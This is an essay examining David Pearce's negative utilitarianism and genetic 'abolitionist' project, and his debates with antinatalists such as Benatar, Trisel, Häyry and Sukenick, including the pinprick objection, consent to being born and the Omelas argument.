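In 2005 Pearce treated the pinprick objection to negative utilitarianism as a serious problem. He found it ad hoc to reply that a pinprick is too mild to count as suffering, because that requires a cut-off nobody can locate. He argued instead that talk of pinpricks trivialises the view, since the real world contains agony and despair, and that our moral intuitions are poor guides because natural selection shaped them. He also argued that classical utilitarians, who count pleasure as well as pain, face the same problem.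 If the world's pleasures and pains were exactly balanced, one more pinprick would oblige them to destroy everything. Even so, he admitted that it was unclear how to make negative utilitarianism coherent again.

By 2021 he had a more confident answer. Negative utilitarians want to abolish every experience below hedonic zero, including disappointment. So if a proposal to end the world makes anyone even slightly sad about losing a blissful future, then other things being equal, it isn't a negative utilitarian proposal.

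This argument works against announcing a plan to end the pinprick world, since the announcement would cause more distress than the pinprick. But it doesn't work against ending that world instantly and without warning, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. It is weaker still for the actual world, where, by a negative utilitarian's own standards, preventing centuries of torture, disease and starvation would easily outweigh some sadness about a lost future. Pearce can still say that nobody is able to end the world painlessly and that trying would be disastrous, but this doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what people should do if they could.

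Some people who give priority to suffering avoid the problem by weakening the principle. *against negative utilitarianism*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the strict version "trivially false" and then considers a more popular one, in which only certain terrible forms of suffering, and not a pinprick, outweigh any amount of happiness. This version needs the kind of cut-off that Pearce found arbitrary, but an arbitrary line seems easier to accept than the end of a happy world. Most of his programme would also survive, because preventing torture and severe depression would still be urgent.

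### Trisel's threshold and Benatar's answer

Trisel proposes a way to reduce suffering without extinction or new biology. He recommends the threshold conception of harm, under which parents should not have a child whose life would fall below some level of well-being. Jeff McMahan sets the level at a life "objectively worth living". Eduardo Rivera-López sets it higher, and thinks it is at least presumptively wrong to have a child who will suffer a non-trivial disability or disadvantage, even if the life would be worth living. Trisel calls the approach selective antinatalism, in contrast to Benatar's universal antinatalism.

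Selection would affect genetic redesign differently from antinatalism. If people decline to have children because they carry variants that cause severe suffering, those variants become rarer, but so do any inherited traits that made the carriers so careful. Embryo screening would let many of them have a child by choosing an embryo without the variant.

Trisel thinks most children would meet the threshold. He cites estimates that 94 per cent of children are born without a serious birth defect and that 78 per cent of patients in primary care had no persistent pain in the previous year. But he doubts that the best lives could become much better, and he thinks it would be unwise to remove acute pain by genetic engineering even if we could.

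In his 2012 reply, Benatar attacks these premises but doesn't discuss the threshold itself. He argues that a child born healthy can still suffer assault, cancer or an early death, and that persistent pain is much more likely over a lifetime than in one year. Trisel had also objected that Benatar judges lives against an impossible standard of perfection. Benatar accepts the standard and compares it to marking students' work out of 100 while setting a lower pass mark. In his view, only a perfect life would be no harm to start, though a far worse one may be worth continuing. If that is right, every child falls below the threshold and selective antinatalism becomes universal.

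Benatar's view of the usefulness of pain is surprisingly close to Pearce's. He agrees that people would be worse off without some of their pains, but calls this a terrible feature of sentient life. He writes that "it would be so much better if some pains were not necessary" and if we could have their benefits without the pain, which is what Pearce's gradients of bliss are meant to provide.

Even if genetic redesign ended suffering, Pearce and Benatar would still disagree about the value of coming into existence. Pearce's essay ends by claiming that "coming into existence will be intrinsically good" once suffering is gone. Under Benatar's asymmetry, starting a life with nothing bad in it would do no harm, but that life would be no better than never existing.

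## Pearce's exchanges with antinatalists since 2019

Since 2019, Pearce has discussed antinatalism in interviews and debates, often with antinatalists. In October 2019 he talked to Ryan O'Shea on the Future Grind podcast. The episode, *David Pearce on Ending Suffering*, covers procreation, Pearce's wish to end existence and whether he is an existential risk. In April 2020 Mark J. Maharaj interviewed him for *David Pearce*, an episode of The Exploring Antinatalism Podcast. Pearce gave his fullest written answers a year later on The Philosophy Forum.

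### The Philosophy Forum, 2021

In *Guest Speaker*, forum member Shawn (2021) proposed inviting Pearce. Another member objected that Pearce had no university post, but the moderators invited him anyway and limited each question to 250 words. Two of his questioners, Down The Rabbit Hole and schopenhauer1, were sympathetic to his view of suffering.

Down The Rabbit Hole asked Pearce about Benatar's asymmetry and antinatalism. Pearce replied that he accepts "a version of the asymmetry theory". He says suffering is "self-intimating", meaning that anyone who feels it knows at once that it is bad, whereas nothing is inherently wrong with not existing. This version is simpler than Benatar's because a negative utilitarian doesn't need to explain why missing pleasures don't count. But it will persuade only people who already accept something close to negative utilitarianism.

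He has since qualified that position slightly. In a May 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce called himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian, a label he had learned from Wikipedia. On this view, happiness decides between outcomes that contain equal suffering, so a happy life without any suffering would be better than no life. That fits his 2007 claim that coming into existence will one day be intrinsically good. The view is harder to reconcile with his statement in the Joy interview that abolishing experience below hedonic zero is "all that ethically matters".

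Pearce also told Down The Rabbit Hole that he is a "soft" antinatalist, because bringing pain-ridden life into the world without prior consent is "morally indefensible". He would not accept the theory that the good in life usually outweighs the bad as a reason to have children, and added that "enduring metaphysical egos are fiction". He seems to mean that if no self persists through a life, happiness at forty cannot compensate whoever suffered at ten. That would rule out the usual defence of having children, but it would also imply that a painful operation hurts one self for the sake of another. Few people would describe their own surgery that way, though Pearce can still approve of it if it reduces suffering overall.

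He said he does not campaign for antinatalism and repeated that selection defeats the hard version. This is a weak reason for not campaigning, since by his own standards each couple who stay childless still prevent harm. He gave a better reason in 2025, while discussing negative utilitarianism in general. Most listeners recoil when told that non-existence would have been better than life as it is, and he worries that this harms the abolitionist project.

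Pearce wrote to schopenhauer1 that he shared the same bleak diagnosis and also found it dispiriting that billions of sentient beings will suffer and die before his plan can succeed. He said he could not think of any "sociologically credible alternative", which addresses policy but not an individual's choice.

Another member, Benkei, thought the argument rested on a mistake about causes. Benkei argued that if suffering is part of what life is, life doesn't cause it, just as water doesn't cause itself to be wet. Otherwise, life is only a necessary condition of suffering, since Benkei was alive and not suffering at the time. But people can be responsible for supplying a necessary condition when they know what will follow, and being free of suffering for an hour doesn't show that anyone goes a whole life without it.

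### Consent

In the same forum discussion, a member called counterpunch objected to any editing of the germline, because a change that every later human would inherit seemed too great a risk for treating depression. The member preferred epigenetic therapy, which alters how genes work in one person without passing the change on. An adult could also consent to it.

Pearce answered that later generations could undo an edit, so editing changes only the default. He then applied the demand for consent to ordinary parents. "Children don't consent to be born," he wrote, and if consent is the key issue, "one should stay child-free". counterpunch objected that people who don't exist cannot consent, and that consent is a matter for responsible adults. Pearce replied that those adults evolved to spread their genes, not to judge impartially whether to create someone.

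This reply casts doubt on parents' motives but doesn't answer counterpunch, who can say that nobody's refusal has been overridden if there was nobody to ask. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers a better answer. *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance* (Lo Sapio, 2024) illustrates it with a person trapped in a car that is about to explode. Rescuers may break her arm without asking to get her out, because they are sparing her something worse, but they may not break it to improve her memory. Having a child is like the second case, because a child who is never conceived faces no worse fate from which birth could rescue her.

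Shiffrin's distinction also applies to engineered births. If a couple are going to have a child from a particular embryo anyway, safely editing out a disposition to severe pain resembles the rescue, but creating the embryo does not. So the lack of consent gives counterpunch no special objection to editing, but Pearce cannot use this to justify the births themselves. Engineered children who still suffer will not have agreed to it, and on Pearce's own timetable there will be such children for many generations. Only a child who never experiences anything below hedonic zero would have no suffering to consent to.

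Pearce calls creating "pain-ridden" life indefensible, but his principle does not rule out creating a painless life without permission. Somebody could still object to that. On their view, engineered births would be no better than ordinary ones, and perhaps worse, because the parents would have decided more.

The first engineered children pose a harder problem. Pearce calls all humans untested genetic experiments and accepts that anyone who rejects antinatalism must show that such experiments can be done responsibly, but he conceded, "I'm not convinced that responsible experimentation is yet feasible." When another member, Outlander, asked whether he would enter his own offspring in the trials, he answered, "Recall I'm an antinatalist". The answer is consistent, but it leaves the risk to other people's children. His best defence is that their parents will have children anyway, so an edited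 child should be compared with an unedited child, not with no child. That defence works once editing is safer than ordinary reproduction, and by his own account nobody had shown that.

counterpunch pressed him on why he wanted inherited changes when epigenetic therapy would affect only the patient. Pearce said that prevention is easier than repair. Embryo screening was already available, while researchers had tried the gene-silencing treatment for pain that he had in mind only in mice. Waiting for an adult's consent also has a cost, and he asked whether children born to suffer must wait until they are eighteen to be cured.

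### Häyry and Sukenick's case for extinction

By 2023 some antinatalists were debating whether to adopt Pearce's plan. That year Antinatalist Advocacy organised a conference called Antinatalism at a Crossroads and asked whether antinatalists should campaign against procreation or try to engineer suffering out of existence. Pearce spoke there for about 18 minutes and took questions for another 34 (*The Case for Genome Reform and a Bio-happiness Revolution*, Pearce, 2023). Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland who favours voluntary human extinction, also lectured there. In December, Sukenick brought the two men together on her podcast to discuss the same choice (*Antinatalism Between Happiness and Extinction*, Sukenick, 2023).

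Häyry and Amanda Sukenick published their own answer a few months later, in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024). They accept the usual arguments for antinatalism but doubt that these persuade outsiders. They call the asymmetry "incomprehensible" and the argument from consent "complicated". Their replacement argument starts from Ursula K. Le Guin's short story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery.

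They argue that it is wrong, other things being equal, to contribute to severe pain, deep anguish or hopeless helplessness. A couple's own child will probably escape such a life, but if the line of descendants continues long enough, somebody in it will be truly miserable. Everyone who kept the line going will have contributed to that person's misery. If each person's risk is one in a thousand, about 89 of the 88,572 descendants in Benatar's example would have miserable lives.

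Parents could try to avoid this by urging their children not to reproduce. Häyry and Sukenick quote one father who does this, Danny Shine, who compares it to "throwing water on the fire of hope". Otherwise, they argue, parents will raise their children to believe that having children is what gives life meaning. Adults easily drop the French or piano they learned as children, but most never give up this belief. Häyry and Sukenick conclude that parents who instil it violate a child's right to an open future. Lo Sapio notes that this argument concerns existing people rather than possible ones, so it avoids the puzzle of how anyone can wrong a person who doesn't exist.

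Pearce cannot answer the first part of this argument by pointing to all the happy descendants. He said in 2025 that negative utilitarians will always "walk away from Omelas", even when an immense and joyful city depends on the torment of one child. He and Häyry agree that the child's misery is decisive, but disagree about whether people can have descendants without such misery.

### Whether engineered bliss answers them

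Häyry and Sukenick treat Pearce's plan as a way of evading extinction. They call his 1995 manifesto a relic of "unlimited technological optimism" and complain that its promise is still unfulfilled after three decades. They also call it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for people who want to oppose suffering, reject extinction and perhaps still have children.

The complaint about timing is unfair, since Pearce's 1995 forecast was for the next thousand years or so. In 2021 he said that ending suffering was technically feasible this century, "but not sociologically". By 2025 he expected suffering to last at least several more centuries, and he described the reproductive revolution as stalled since the scandal over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. The complaint about the get-out card is stronger. Pearce's argument doesn't support a couple who have an ordinary child today because their descendants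 may be blissful, but it might comfort them.

In *The Philosophy To End All Philosophy*, an October 2024 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Häyry and Sukenick say that plans for bioengineered bliss "lack any realism". They can't press this objection very hard, because they concede in their book that universal childlessness will probably not happen in our lifetime, "if ever", and appeal instead to the difference that each person can make by not having children. Pearce could likewise say that each child born less prone to pain makes a difference.

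Their objection in principle is that removing suffering "leaves the question of imposition unanswered". If Pearce's plan worked and no child ever suffered, the argument from Omelas would fail, because no descendant would be miserable. It might fail well before suffering was eliminated. In a family line with one child per generation, if the risk of a miserable life began at one in a thousand and halved each generation, the chance that any descendant would have a miserable life would stay below one in five hundred. In a growing family, the risk per child would have to fall faster than the number of children rose to keep the total chance low.

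The objection about upbringing could still apply to blissful children, because their parents might pressure them into having children. Häyry and Sukenick hold that everyone needs to make their own choices, and a need can go unmet without hurting. Benatar's example of the contented slaves supports them. But the objection is to how parents raise children, and parents could meet it by leaving the question open. Parents who do that now still risk having a miserable descendant, according to Häyry and Sukenick, but the dilemma would disappear if that risk were gone.

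A parent who chose a child's hedonic set-point would be imposing something too. Pearce replies that a higher set-point doesn't oblige anybody to change their values or relationships. That may be true of an adult who decides to raise her own, but a child whose parents set it before birth has no earlier values to keep, and if she would have chosen a more melancholy temperament, she never gets the chance. It is debatable whether this wrongs her, but it seems a minor complaint compared with the severe suffering that motivates antinatalists.

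One of the book's authors more or less conceded the main point in a comment under the post. A reader had asked how the book dealt with Albert Camus, who thought people should live in defiance of life's absurdity. The author denied being a pessimist and said the aim was simply to avoid the risk of creating another person who would suffer badly. If that is the reason, it would no longer apply once the risk was gone.

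In a longer comment, a critic objected that Häyry and Sukenick cite no evidence for their claim that many antinatalists on social media "abhor the idea of human extinction". According to the critic, when Häyry was challenged on this, he produced a video that dated from after the book's publication. The critic also said that the argument about miserable descendants had circulated online for at least a decade. If so, Häyry and Sukenick deserve less credit for the argument, but it is no weaker. The complaint about evidence is more serious, because they present Pearce's popularity partly as a symptom of this supposed fear of extinction.

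### Whether Pearce is an antinatalist

Häyry and Sukenick are surely right that humanity will die out if nobody has children and everybody eventually dies, but it doesn't follow that antinatalists must want extinction. Torres (2020) argues in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?* that someone could oppose all procreation and still value humanity's survival, because life-extending technology might let a final generation live indefinitely. Häyry and Sukenick answer that accidents and violence would still kill people, so the technology would only postpone extinction.

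They also doubt that antinatalists can treat extinction as an unwanted side effect, as rescuers might treat the bones they break in pulling people from a burning house. They argue that the rescuers would avoid breaking bones if they could, but antinatalists who object to the badness of future lives have no reason to avoid extinction. But these antinatalists would have a reason in the case Pearce describes, since the lives he proposes to create would not be bad.

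The remaining dispute is over what "antinatalism" means, which a panel that included Benatar discussed in August 2024. The Cambridge Dictionary added an entry that year covering both the belief that having children is wrong and the belief that people should be encouraged not to have them. Häyry wants a stricter usage. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), his account of his views, proposes calling people who merely want fewer births "selective pronatalists". Lo Sapio defines antinatalism as the position that procreation is always wrong. This definition seems to rule out the "antinatalist procreationism" he then defends, which permits some births to keep the species alive.

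Pearce fits none of these neatly. He condemns ordinary births more severely than somebody who just wants a smaller population, yet he looks forward to a time when births will be good. Häyry could reasonably call his opposition conditional for that reason, but the same is true of anyone who objects to birth because of the suffering it brings. That includes Benatar, whose asymmetry implies that starting a life with nothing bad in it does no harm, though he doesn't expect anybody to have such a life.
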